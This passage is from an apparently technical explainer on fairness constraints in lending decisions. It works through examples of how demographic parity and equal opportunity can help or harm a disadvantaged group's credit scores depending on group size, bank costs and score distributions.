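This is the bank's profit on the marginal B borrower, divided by that profit plus its loss on the marginal A borrower. Using the harm threshold, β0, gives the share below which parity does active harm. At 65.6%, the marginal borrowers come from band 5 in A and band 2 in B, so g₀ = 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or 11.1%. Using the matching rate, β̄, gives the share below which parity does relative harm. At 42.5%, the marginal borrowers come from band 4 in A and band 1 in B, so g₀ = 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or 42.9%. Each calculation is valid only if the rate used is lower than B's unconstrained rate. For active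 harm, this means B's unconstrained rate must be high enough to harm A if the bank applied it to A.

Both corollaries show that certain population shares exist, but not that a real group is likely to have one of them. In the running example, parity helps A only if A makes up close to half of applicants, which many protected groups don't. The range of shares also depends on the bank's costs and the two score distributions, so the example doesn't show that parity is bad for minorities in general.

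If the bank loses 10 on a default instead of 4, parity helps A instead of harming it. The bank's break-even point rises to 90.9%, so without the rule it lends only to band 1, which is 10% of A and 50% of B, and A's mean rises by 6.4 points. Parity cannot cause active harm here, because B's rate of 50% is below A's harm threshold. It cannot cause relative harm either, because A would gain 9.4 points at that rate. With A at 18% of applicants, the bank chooses a common rate of 30%, and A's mean rises by 12.4 points, nearly twice as much as without the rule.

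This fits the 2018 simulation on American credit scores, where raising the bank's loss in the same way removed the active harm. A bank that loses more from a default leaves more of A's good borrowers without loans. It also approves a smaller share of B, so A has a lower rate to match. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that fairness rules may work better for a minority where profit maximisation is less aligned with borrowers' interests. That can only be true when the bank is too cautious, not when it is an extractive lender.

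### Would the bank cut lending to group B instead?

An obvious objection is that equal rates don't require anyone to make bad loans. The bank could leave A at 20% and bring B down to match, in which case A would lose nothing. The bank is free to do this, but it would usually be giving up a lot of money. Here is its expected profit from 1,000 applicants at each of the candidate rates:

| Common rate | A is 10% of applicants | A is 18% | A is 50% | A is 80% |
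|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 145 | 141 | 125 | **110** |
| 30% | 210 | 198 | **150** | 105 |
| 50% | 325 | **285** | 125 | −25 |
| 75% | **331** | 246 | −94 | −413 |

When A is a tenth of applicants, cutting B to 20% would bring in less than half as much as raising A to 75%. A must make up more than three quarters of applicants before the bank prefers to leave A alone and adjust only B. A lender that specialises in people with poor credit might have such a pool, but a high-street bank probably wouldn't.

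Between the extremes, the bank does both. With A at 18%, it raises A's rate from 20% to 50% and cuts B's from 75% to 50%. The objection is partly right, because the bank often does select fewer people from B, but this protects A only if the cut is deep enough. If scores varied smoothly, the bank would always cut B's rate at least slightly, because the last borrower it accepts from B earns it almost nothing.

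*From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) proves that if applicants come in only two types, profitable and unprofitable, the institution never mixes the two methods. Either it accepts every profitable applicant in the advantaged group and adds unprofitable ones from the disadvantaged group until the rates match, or it accepts only the profitable applicants in the disadvantaged group and rejects profitable ones from the advantaged group until the rates match. The choice depends only on the groups' shares and on what the institution gains or loses on each type. If everyone in the running example were in band 1 or band 5, the bank would switch from over-lending to A to under-lending to B once A's share passed 0.75 / 2.75, or about 27%.

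*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) focuses on "levelling down", a term critics of fairness rules use for equality that comes from making people worse off. Parity for a group that makes up 80% of applicants is a pure case, because B's mean rises by 12.8 points instead of 42.2 and A gains nothing. Someone worried only about harm to A should prefer this to over-lending, but it is a weak argument for the rule.

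Some institutions, such as a university with a fixed number of places, can't choose their overall selection rate. Under parity, that rate applies to both groups, regardless of A's size. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) studies this case for a decision-maker who cares about people's welfare and not about profit. A parameter sets how strongly the decision-maker favours the worse off. As the number of places grows, parity increasingly requires selecting people from the protected group who gain little. In one scenario with places for 80% of applicants, parity requires selecting some people whom selection would harm, and no setting of the parameter leads the decision-maker to choose it. The problem with equal rates is therefore not limited to profit-seeking institutions such as banks.

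### Partial enforcement

Few institutions have to match their rates exactly. Liu and colleagues model a softer rule by subtracting a penalty from the bank's utility, which in the simplest version is proportional to the gap between the two rates:

U − λ·|β_A − β_B|.

The weight λ measures how strictly demographic parity is enforced. When λ is zero, the bank maximises utility without the constraint. As λ grows, the gap in selection rates never widens and A's rate never falls, and above some finite value the bank complies fully. For values in between, the bank raises A's rate as long as g_A·u(Q_A(β_A)) + λ is positive, meaning the penalty it avoids exceeds the money it loses. It cuts B's rate if the penalty it avoids exceeds the profit it would give up.

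For the case where parity does most damage, with A at 10% of applicants, the bank never finds it worth cutting B, and the result is:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Change in A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | 20% | 75% | +10.5 |
| 0.025 to 0.1 | 30% | 75% | +12.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 50% | 75% | +9.4 |
| Above 0.2 | 75% | 75% | −5.6 |

(The jumps come from the bands. With smoothly varying scores, the rates would move gradually.)

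As enforcement tightens, A's selection rate keeps rising, but its welfare rises and then falls. A would reach the top of its outcome curve with a penalty at about a quarter of full strength. Heavier penalties reduce its welfare from there, and at full strength the rule does active harm.

The last part of the gap is also the most expensive for the bank to close. Narrowing the gap from 55 percentage points to 25 costs the bank 22.5 per 1,000 applicants, and closing the remaining 25 points costs another 50. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of models that predict a number rather than a yes-or-no decision. In one simulation, a tolerance of half the original gap removed almost half of the disparity, with about a quarter of the accuracy loss that exact parity would have caused. In the lending example, both the bank and group A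 have reason to oppose closing the last of the gap.

Regulators are more likely to set a tolerance than a penalty, but this makes little difference to the analysis. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates Menon and Williamson's 2018 result that a limit on the difference between the two selection rates, or on their ratio, is equivalent to a penalty of some suitable weight. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves that if the rates may differ by up to ε, the most profitable policy makes them differ by exactly ε, unless the unconstrained rates already comply.

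The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. (*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) gives the mathematical form.) For each extra 1% of B, the bank now has to take on only an extra 0.8% of A, so the loss on A gets a weight of 0.8 in the bank's calculation. In the running example:

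| A's population share | Full parity: share of A selected | Change in A's mean | Four-fifths rule: share of A selected | Share of B selected | Change in A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | −5.6 | 60% | 75% | +3.4 |
| 18% | 50% | +9.4 | 50% | 62.5% | +9.4 |
| 30% | 50% | +9.4 | 40% | 50% | +10.9 |
| 50% | 30% | +12.4 | 30% | 37.5% | +12.4 |

The tolerance turns active harm into relative harm for the smallest group, and relative harm into a slight improvement for a group with a 30% share. At an 18% share, it benefits only B.

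The 80% ratio has no special significance here. When A is a tenth of applicants, the bank keeps B at 75%, so A's rate is 75% times the ratio the regulator requires. A nine-tenths rule would put A at 67.5%, past its harm threshold. The ratio could be no higher than about 57% to avoid relative harm, and 40% would be best for A. A regulator who wants the ratio to protect the group's welfare would have to work it out from the outcome curve, and would probably get a different answer for each market.

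Pressure on American lenders to meet any such ratio has weakened. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, in effect since July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a facially neutral practice (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). A former senior CFPB official thinks the courts may reject the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. The CFPB contrasts the Act with the Fair Housing Act, which does permit such claims. In employment, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the responsible federal agency is close to withdrawing its decades-old disparate impact guidelines, and the four-fifths rule would presumably be withdrawn with them.

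## Equal opportunity: harm by selecting too many and harm by selecting too few

Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group's repayers, the people who would repay a loan if they got one. In the running example, the unconstrained bank lends to 31% of A's repayers and 82% of B's. As under demographic parity, the bank can close that gap by lending more to A, less to B, or both. But the resulting lending rates are different, and for some pairs of groups, A receives fewer loans than it would without the constraint.

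### The transfer function

Under equal opportunity, each group's selection rate determines the other's, though the two need not be equal. Liu and colleagues describe this link with a transfer function, G. If the bank selects a share β of group A, then G(β) is the share of group B it must select to get the same true positive rate.

To calculate G, it helps to rewrite the true positive rate in terms of the selection rate:

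TPR = selection rate × (repayment rate among those selected) / (repayment rate in the whole group).

The overall repayment rate is 57.5% in A and 84.25% in B. The top 20% of A repay 90% of the time, so lending to them reaches 0.20 × 0.90 / 0.575, or 31.3%, of A's repayers. To reach the same share of B's repayers, the bank has to lend to 27.8% of B, so G(20%) = 27.8%.

| Share of A selected (β) | True positive rate in both groups | Share of B selected, G(β) |
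|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.3% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| 41.5% | 56.4% | 50% |
| 50% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
| 73.6% | 81.6% | 75% |
| 86.4% | 90.5% | 85% |

In every row but the last, the bank selects a smaller share of A than of B. A's top scorers repay far more often than the average member of A, so a few loans reach a large share of the group's repayers. Most people in B repay, so its repayers are spread more evenly across the group and the bank must lend to more of B to reach the same share. The order reverses at selection rates above about 80%, but the bank has no reason to go that far, because only 75% of B are profitable borrowers.

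### How the bank chooses the common rate

Theorem 6.2 gives the bank's best choice. Writing s_A and s_B for the whole-group repayment rates, the bank should keep raising A's selection rate β, and B's along with it, as long as

g_A·s_A·u(Q_A(β))/ρ(Q_A(β)) + g_B·s_B·u(Q_B(G(β)))/ρ(Q_B(G(β))) > 0.

This is the condition for demographic parity with two changes. Dividing u by ρ converts the bank's profit per loan into its profit per repaid loan. Multiplying by s accounts for the number of repayers in each group, since raising a group's true positive rate by one percentage point means lending to another 1% of its repayers.

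| Band | Chance of repayment | Bank's gain per loan | Bank's gain per repaid loan, u/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +0.75 | +0.79 |
| 2 | 85% | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 60% | −1.00 | −1.67 |
| 5 | 40% | −2.00 | −5.00 |

Finding one repayer in band 5 takes 2.5 loans on average, and the bank loses 2 on each. Equal opportunity therefore makes the least promising borrowers a particularly expensive way to comply. (The last column also rises with the score, which is the condition under which Liu and colleagues prove that the bank's best policy is still a threshold rule in each group.)

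The difference matters most when A makes up 100 of the 1,000 applicants. Under demographic parity, the bank goes from lending to 50% of both groups to lending to 75%, because 25 extra loans in A allow it to make 225 more in B. Under equal opportunity, when the bank lends to 50% of A, it already lends to 58.8% of B. To reach 75% of B, it would have to make about 24 more loans in A, losing 47, and would gain only 37 from the 146 loans this adds in B. The bank therefore stops at 50% of A.

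Under parity, lending to another 1% of A always allows the bank to lend to another 1% of B. Under equal opportunity, lending to another 1% of A from band 5 allows it to lend to only another 0.69% of B from band 2, because so few of the new A borrowers will repay. The trade is better for the bank higher up the scale, where another 1% of A from band 3 allows another 1.16% of B from band 1. The bank therefore has more reason under equal opportunity than under parity to make the loans that help A.

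### Harm by selecting too many

The common true positive rate always lies between the two groups' unconstrained rates, for the same reason that the common selection rate does under parity. In the running example, the bank could therefore select from 20% to 73.6% of A, depending on A's share of the population.

| A's population share | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Change in A's mean | Effect on A |
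|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.9% | 73.6% | 75% | −4.8 | Active harm |
| 7.9% to 20.5% | 50% | 58.8% | +9.4 | Relative harm |
| 20.5% to 41.0% | 41.5% | 50% | +10.6 | Slight relative improvement |
| 41.0% to 77.6% | 30% | 39.3% | +12.4 | Relative improvement |
| Above 77.6% | 20% | 27.8% | +10.5 | None |

Corollary 3.4 implies that equal opportunity can cause active harm here. For any selection rate β above A's unconstrained rate, equal opportunity will push A's rate past β if A's population share is small enough and B's unconstrained rate is higher than G(β), the matching rate for B. A's harm threshold is 65.6%, and G(65.6%) is 69.5%. The bank would lend to 75% of B without the constraint, so the condition on B's rate holds.

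The formula for the population share below which harm begins is the same as under parity, except that s·u/ρ replaces u. For active harm, the marginal borrowers come from band 5 in A and band 2 in B, which gives 0.248 / (0.248 + 2.875), or 7.9%. For relative harm, they come from band 4 in A and band 2 in B, which gives 0.248 / (0.248 + 0.958), or 20.5%.

By Corollary 3.2(b), equal opportunity leaves A better off than the unconstrained rule for a range of population shares when some selection rates for A between its unconstrained rate and β̄ (42.5% in the example) have matching rates for B below B's unconstrained rate. In the example, the range of shares is 20.5% to 77.6%, compared with 42.9% to 75% under parity, but the improvement is only about 0.1 points in the lower part of the equal-opportunity range.

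Here are the two rules side by side:

| A's population share | Change in A's mean under demographic parity | Change in A's mean under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.6 | −4.8 |
| 10% | −5.6 | +9.4 |
| 18% | +9.4 | +9.4 |
| 30% | +9.4 | +10.6 |
| 50% | +12.4 | +12.4 |

Group A does at least as well under equal opportunity as under parity at every population share in this example. At a 10% share, parity does active harm, while equal opportunity does only relative harm. The bank also prefers equal opportunity to parity, because it expects a profit of 345 per 1,000 applicants instead of 331, compared with 404 under no constraint. Group B does worse under equal opportunity than under parity. Its selection rate drops to 58.8% instead of staying at 75%, and its mean rises by 35.5 points instead of 42.2.

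### Groups that differ only by a shift in scores

Corollary 3.5 gives one set of conditions under which equal opportunity is certain to be the safer rule. Suppose the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is shifted lower, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. Suppose also that lending to everyone in A who scores above A's mean would raise that mean. Then, for some range of population shares, demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity does not. And whenever demographic parity raises A's mean, equal opportunity does too.

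The proof uses two facts about shifted groups. First, G(β) is higher than β at every selection rate, so the bank is always further down B's list than it would be under parity and has less to gain from the next B borrower. Second, when the bank is lending to people below A's mean, the next loan in A adds proportionally less to A's true positive rate than the next loan in B adds to B's, so lending more to A is a less effective way for the bank to comply. Suppose the whole-group repayment rates are 65% in A and 90% in B, and the marginal borrowers at some selection rate have repayment chances of 60% and 85%. Both are five points below their group's average, but five points is a larger fraction of 65 than of 90.

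Liu and colleagues consider the condition about above-average borrowers reasonable, since a group that failed it would have scores so low that even loans to its higher-scoring half would hurt it on average. The other conditions are much stricter, and few pairs of real groups will have distributions of identical shape. The result also requires B's unconstrained rate to exceed A's harm threshold, since otherwise parity could not cause active harm.

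The corollary also doesn't establish how wide the range of population shares is. In the running example, the same pattern appears for population shares between 7.9% and 11.1%, although the groups don't meet the corollary's conditions, since most of A's members are at the bottom and most of B's are at the top. That range is narrow, which makes it a weak basis for preferring one rule.

### A case where equal opportunity is the worse rule

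Since neither rule is always safer, Liu and colleagues think it difficult to compare them without both groups' full score distributions. We can construct a case in which parity helps A and equal opportunity harms it by keeping the running example's payoffs and changing the groups:

| Chance of repayment | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% |
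| 5% | 0% | 50% |

The unconstrained bank lends to 10% of A and 50% of B, and A's mean rises by 6.4 points. If A makes up a tenth of all applicants, the bank mostly cares about keeping its good borrowers in B.

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to 50% of A. The extra loans all go to people with a 75% chance of repaying, who gain from them on average, and A's mean rises by 13.9 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank must match B's true positive rate, which is 95% because the half of B it selects contains nearly all of B's repayers. A's repayers are spread across the whole group, so reaching 95% of them means lending to 92.6% of A, and A's mean falls by 11.7 points.

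Equal opportunity was the more cautious rule in the running example because the score concentrated A's repayers near the top of their group more than it did B's. Here the score concentrates B's repayers more. An assessor can check which case applies by calculating the share of A the bank would need to select to match B's current true positive rate. If that share exceeds B's current selection rate, equal opportunity allows a higher maximum selection rate for A than parity does, and could take A further along its outcome curve.

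### Harm by selecting too few

Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity can make the bank select a smaller share of A than it would without the constraint. Corollary 3.6 describes the case where, under the unconstrained rule, A has a lower selection rate than B but a higher true positive rate. The bank then complies by lowering A's true positive rate, raising B's, or both.

Here is such a case, again with the same payoffs:

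| Chance of repayment | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 70% | 0% |

The unconstrained bank lends to everyone with a 95% chance of repaying, which is 30% of A and 50% of B. Few people in A would repay, but the bank lends to almost all of those who would, so A's true positive rate is 89%. In B, many of the people it turns away would have repaid, so B's true positive rate is 56%.

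The bank could equalise the groups' true positive rates by still lending to 30% of A and raising the share of B that gets loans from 50% to 87.6%. If A makes up 100 of 1,000 applicants, that would mean about 338 more loans to people in B with a 75% chance of repaying, at a total loss of 85. Or it could refuse 11 of the 30 good borrowers in A, which would cost it 8. The bank refuses the borrowers in A because that loses less money.

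| Rule | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Change in A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30% | 50% | +19.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 18.8% | 50% | +12.0 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | −8.6 |

Both rules leave A worse off than no rule would, equal opportunity by selecting too few of its members and demographic parity by selecting too many. Under equal opportunity, the bank denies loans to people in A who have a 95% chance of repaying. Demographic parity makes it lend to people in A who have a 5% chance, and each of those loans lowers the borrower's expected score by 139 points. If an assessor found only that "the fairness rule hurts group A" and replaced one rule with the other, the group would still be harmed.

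The errors also occur over different ranges. Parity harms A only if A makes up less than 16.7% of applicants, because with a larger A the bank prefers to cut B to 30%. Equal opportunity harms A at any share below 52.9%. So if A made up 30% of applicants, parity would do it no harm and equal opportunity would still cut its loans by more than a third. Above 52.9%, the bank leaves A alone and lends more to B. (Liu and colleagues state the corollary without this exception. With smoothly varying scores there would be none, because the last A borrower would earn the bank almost nothing and it would always cut A at least slightly.)

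Weaker enforcement can help A when the danger is over-selection, but it doesn't help here. As the penalty for unequal rates grows, A's selection rate can only stay the same or fall. Every loan the bank withdraws would have helped the borrower on average, so no level of enforcement improves A's mean.

### Why a group can have fewer loans but a higher true positive rate

It may seem odd that the group with less access to credit could have the higher true positive rate. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, proved that a gap in selection rates doesn't determine which group has the higher true positive rate. Their proof starts from the fact that a bank's loans go either to people who would repay or to people who would not:

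selection rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR,

where FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. Subtracting B's version from A's splits the gap in selection rates into three parts:

β_A − β_B = s_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − s_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (s_A − s_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

In this example, A's selection rate is 20 percentage points lower than B's. A's higher true positive rate raises its selection rate relative to B's by 10.6 points, its lower false positive rate lowers it by 9.8, and its lower repayment rate (32%, compared with 85% in B) lowers it by 20.8. A's selection rate is lower mainly because a smaller share of its members would repay, even though the bank approves a larger share of those who would. If the two groups had the same repayment rate and the same false positive rate, only their true positive rates could make their selection rates differ, so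 the group with the lower selection rate would have the lower true positive rate.

Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of harm to high inequality within group A. When a group consists of some very strong applicants and many very weak ones, a profit-maximising bank accepts nearly all the applicants in that group who would repay. But the inequality need not be extreme. In their example, scores run from 1 to 6, the chance of success is proportional to the score, and the institution breaks even at 4. In one version of it, 80% of A score 5 and 20% score 1, while 90% of B score 5 and 10% score 3. The institution selects 80% of A and 90% of B, but A's true positive rate is 95.2% and B's is 93.8%. A is the disadvantaged group by any ordinary reading of the scores, because B has at least as large a share of its members above every possible cut-off. Yet under equal opportunity, B would still be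 the group in need of help.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises error rates more broadly on these grounds. When groups have different distributions of risk, a single cut-off will generally give them different error rates, and the paper argues that this difference reflects the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. The example fits this argument well, because the unconstrained bank applied the same standard to everyone and A's high true positive rate was not favourable treatment that needed correcting.

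The same problem can arise outside lending. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening for diabetes, where equal opportunity would mean screening the same share of the people in each group who have the disease. In its example, a clinic could do this by screening White patients whose estimated risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. A White patient with a 1% risk would then be screened, but an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not. The paper argues that such a policy harms some people in both groups.

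### Which group the rule treats as disadvantaged

Some results that appear to rule out harm by under-selection depend on how they define the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove, for a close variant of equal opportunity, that giving more weight to equality never lowers the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate. They define that group as the one that bears more of the burden being equalised, which for this rule is the share of the group who would repay and are refused. In the under-selection example, that share is 3.5% of A and 37.5% of B, so B is the disadvantaged group by their definition, and the theorem allows the bank to lower A's acceptance rate. Yang and colleagues' finding that a constraint never raises the disadvantaged group's cut-off can hold here only if "disadvantaged" is read the same way. Before relying on such a guarantee, an assessor should check that it protects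 the group the regulator had in mind.

Valdrighi and colleagues also study a version of the rule that reduces the larger of the two burdens instead of equalising them. This version never lowers either group's acceptance rate, so in the example the bank would keep A at 30% and lend more to B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* similarly proposes a minimum rate that every group must reach. An institution can't meet that minimum by treating the better-off group worse.

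A minimum rate would prevent under-selection, but it could make over-selection harder to avoid. Suppose a regulator in the running example required the bank to lend to at least 80% of the repayers in each group. The bank would have to select 71% of A, and A's mean would fall by 3.4 points. Under equal opportunity, a bank with many applicants from A avoids this harm by lending less to B. A minimum rate removes that option, so the harm would occur whatever A's share of the population was.

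## How the score distribution decides between harm and benefit

In the lending example, the effect of demographic parity on group A depends just as much on how its members' scores are distributed as on the group's size and the bank's losses. If two groups of the same size face the same bank and the same rule but have different score distributions, one can benefit while the other is harmed.

### A test based on repayment rates

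An assessor can tell harm from benefit by how often the selected people succeed. Suppose a constraint makes the bank keep everyone in group A it would have selected anyway and add some more. The constraint does relative harm exactly when the added people's average success rate is below the group's break-even point. It does active harm exactly when the average success rate of everyone selected from the group is below that point. This test is not in the paper by Liu and colleagues, but it follows from their linear model.

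With c₊ and c₋ as before for the effects of repayment and default, and p for the group's break-even point, a borrower's expected score change can be written as

Δ(x) = (c₊ − c₋) × (ρ(x) − p).

Adding up over everyone selected gives the change in the group's mean:

Δμ = (c₊ − c₋) × β × (r − p),

where β is the selection rate and r is the average repayment chance of the people selected. In the example, c₊ − c₋ is 225 points and p is 66.7%. The first two factors are positive, so the mean falls if and only if r is below p.

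For relative harm, let n be the extra share of the group that the constraint adds and r_new the average repayment chance of those people. The borrowers whom the bank would have selected anyway contribute the same amount with or without the constraint, so the constraint changes the group's mean by

(c₊ − c₋) × n × (r_new − p),

which is negative if and only if r_new is below p.

A default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and a repayment raises it by 75, so it takes two repayments to offset one default, a repayment rate of 66.7%. In the running example, with A at 10% of applicants, parity adds 55 borrowers from every 100 members of A. Of these, 29.5 are expected to repay and 25.5 to default. Their repayment rate of 53.6% is below 66.7%, so parity does relative harm. Including the 20 people the bank would have selected anyway, 47.5 out of 75 are expected to repay, or 63.3%, so parity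 also does active harm. The formula gives 225 × 0.75 × (63.3% − 66.7%), which is the fall of 5.6 points found earlier.

Active harm requires a lower repayment rate among new borrowers than relative harm does, because the new borrowers' net loss of points must exceed the original borrowers' net gain. In the running example, 90% of the original borrowers repay, so the new borrowers' repayment rate would have to be below 58.2% to cause active harm.

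The test works whether the bank picks the extra borrowers from the top of the list or by lot. It assumes that repayment and default change everyone's score by the same amounts, and that the constraint only adds people. When equal opportunity makes the bank select fewer members of A, the test is reversed, and the rule does harm if the people it excludes would have repaid more than 66.7% of the time.

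### Three versions of group A

To isolate the effect of the distribution, we can compare three different score distributions for group A and keep everything else fixed. Group B keeps its distribution, A makes up 10% of applicants, and the bank still gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when it defaults.

| Chance of repayment | Bottom-heavy A (the running example) | Mixed A | Middle-heavy A |
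|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 85% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 75% | 10% | 15% | 55% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Under parity, the bank chooses a common rate of 75% in all three cases. Group B has nine applicants for each one from A, so raising the common rate adds nine B borrowers for each new A borrower. Up to 75%, the bank gains at least 2.25 in total from those nine and loses at most 2 on the A borrower. Above 75%, it would lose money on the added borrowers from both groups.

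| | Bottom-heavy A | Mixed A | Middle-heavy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected without the constraint | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Repayment rate of those whom parity adds | 53.6% | 60.5% | 73.8% |
| Repayment rate of everyone selected under parity | 63.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Change in mean without the constraint | +10.5 | +12.6 | +7.3 |
| Change in mean under parity | −5.6 | +5.6 | +16.9 |
| Effect of parity | Active harm | Relative harm only | Relative improvement |

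The middle-heavy group gets the fewest loans from an unconstrained bank and gains the most from parity. More than half of its members have a 75% chance of repaying. That is too low for the bank, which needs 80%, but high enough for the borrowers, who need 66.7%. Nearly all the loans that parity adds go to these people.

Nobody could have predicted this from selection rates alone. Without the constraint, the gap in selection rates between A and B is 50 percentage points for the mixed group, 55 for the bottom-heavy group and 60 for the middle-heavy group. Compared with no constraint, parity leaves the mixed group 6.9 points worse off and the bottom-heavy group 16.1 points worse off, but the middle-heavy group 9.6 points better off. A wide gap means that the bank refuses many people in A, who may or may not be better off with a loan.

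Equal opportunity produces the same pattern with smaller effects. Under it, the bank selects 50% of the bottom-heavy group, 65% of the mixed group and 73.7% of the middle-heavy group, and their mean scores rise by 9.4, 11.6 and 17.1 points. The added borrowers repay 65.0%, 65.6% and 74.1% of the time. The bottom-heavy and mixed groups therefore suffer slight relative harm, and the middle-heavy group gains.

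### The people between the two break-even points

The three groups differ in how many of their members score between the two break-even points and how many score below both. The people in between, whom a constraint can usefully add to those selected, make up 10% of the bottom-heavy group, 15% of the mixed group and 55% of the middle-heavy group. The shares below both points are 70%, 60% and 30%, respectively.

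The bank lends to people from the top of the group down, so the harm depends on how far down it goes. At a common rate of 75%, it refuses a quarter of group A. If no more than a quarter of the group were below 66.7%, every loan would raise the borrower's expected score. The middle-heavy group slightly exceeds that limit, with 30% of its members below 66.7%. As a result, 5 in every 100 members get a loan that lowers their expected score, compared with 45 in every 100 in the bottom-heavy group.

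An assessor can use this for a quick check that doesn't require knowing A's population share. Under parity the bank refuses at least as large a share of A as it now refuses of B. So if the share of A below the group's break-even point is no larger than the share of B that the bank now refuses, parity will add no loans that are expected to hurt the borrower. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the middle-heavy group shows.

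The bank's cost of compliance also indicates whether parity harms the group, because both depend on how often the added borrowers repay. Parity leaves lending to B unchanged in all three cases, so the whole cost comes from the extra loans to A. That cost is 72.5 per 100 members of the bottom-heavy group, 48.8 for the mixed group and 18.8 for the middle-heavy group, which benefits most from parity. At the group's break-even point, an extra loan loses the bank 0.67 on average, or two thirds of its profit on a repaid loan. Parity does relative harm when the average loss is larger than that, as it is in the bottom-heavy and mixed groups.

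### Why summary statistics can mislead

A disadvantaged group's average score can be enough to rule out active harm. If more than 66.7% of the whole group would repay, even lending to everyone would raise the group's mean score. The outcome curve then starts at zero and ends above zero, and because it is concave, it is never negative in between. No threshold rule could therefore do active harm to the middle-heavy group, where 69.5% would repay.

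An average below 66.7% leaves the question open. In the mixed group, only 62.5% would repay, but its harm threshold is a selection rate of 84.4%, which parity cannot reach because the bank lends to only 75% of B. Groups with exactly the same average can also have very different results. Here are four with an average repayment chance of 57.5%, each making up 10% of applicants and each facing a parity rate of 75%:

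| Members of group A | Change in mean without the constraint | Change in mean under parity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 57.5% chance | 0 | −15.5 |
| Bottom-heavy A | +10.5 | −5.6 |
| 35% have a 90% chance and 65% have a 40% chance | +18.4 | −5.6 |
| 75% have a 75% chance and 25% have a 5% chance | 0 | +14.1 |

Once the average and the selection rate are fixed, the result under parity depends on whom the bank refuses. In two rows, it refuses a quarter of the group, all with a 40% chance of repaying, so the people it accepts have the same average and parity gives the same −5.6. In the bottom row, the people it refuses have a 5% chance. Everyone else in that group must then have a chance well above 57.5%, and they all benefit.

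A long lower tail can therefore harm the group only to the extent that the rule leads the bank to lend to people in it. Half of the bottom-heavy group has a 40% chance of repaying, and parity gives loans to half of those people. If the repayment chances of those without loans fell from 40% to 5%, the group's average would drop to 48.8%, but its results would stay the same with or without parity, because the bank lends to none of them in either case. Under equal opportunity, a worse tail can even protect the group, because fewer people would repay and the bank could reach a given share of them with fewer loans. With the longer tail, matching B's current true positive rate would mean lending to 55.7% of A instead of 73.6%.

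Inequality within the group has mixed effects. A bank that can tell strong applicants from weak ones will lend to the strong ones without being told to, which raises the group's unconstrained result. Parity then has fewer good borrowers left to add. In the group split between 90% and 40%, every added borrower has a 40% chance, and parity takes the group's mean from +18.4 to −5.6, the largest drop in the table. But perfect equality gives the worst result under parity itself, −15.5, because there are no strong borrowers to offset the rest. Inequality makes relative harm more likely when it takes the form of a gap, with few people between the two break-even points. (It is also what can make equal opportunity select too few people.)

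Finally, Liu and colleagues consider the case where B's distribution dominates A's, meaning that a larger share of B than of A scores above any given cut-off. They regard this as a realistic description of a disadvantaged group. When a score means the same repayment chance in both groups, domination guarantees that the unconstrained bank selects at least as large a share of B as of A, so parity cannot reduce lending to A. But more lending can still harm A. B dominates the bottom-heavy, mixed and middle-heavy versions of A, and parity harms two of them and helps the third.

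Domination is more informative between two versions of the same group. The mixed group dominates the bottom-heavy one, so at any selection rate its next borrower is at least as likely to repay, and its outcome curve is never lower. An assessor who is unsure about A's scores can therefore draw the curve for a distribution that is surely too pessimistic and treat it as a worst case. If parity does no active harm under that distribution, it does none under the true one at the same selection rate.

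### The 2018 simulation on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested their model on real score distributions from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which Congress had ordered to find out how credit scoring affected different groups. TransUnion, one of the three national credit agencies, supplied the credit records of a random sample of 301,536 people as of June 2003, along with their TransRisk scores, which measure credit risk. About 20% of these people had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, although papers that use the data usually describe them as 301,536 scores.

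Credit records don't include race, so the Federal Reserve had the sample matched to applications for Social Security cards, on which people can state it. Until 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other". For people who last applied before then, researchers used a statistical model to estimate which of the later categories they would have chosen, so some of the racial labels may be wrong.

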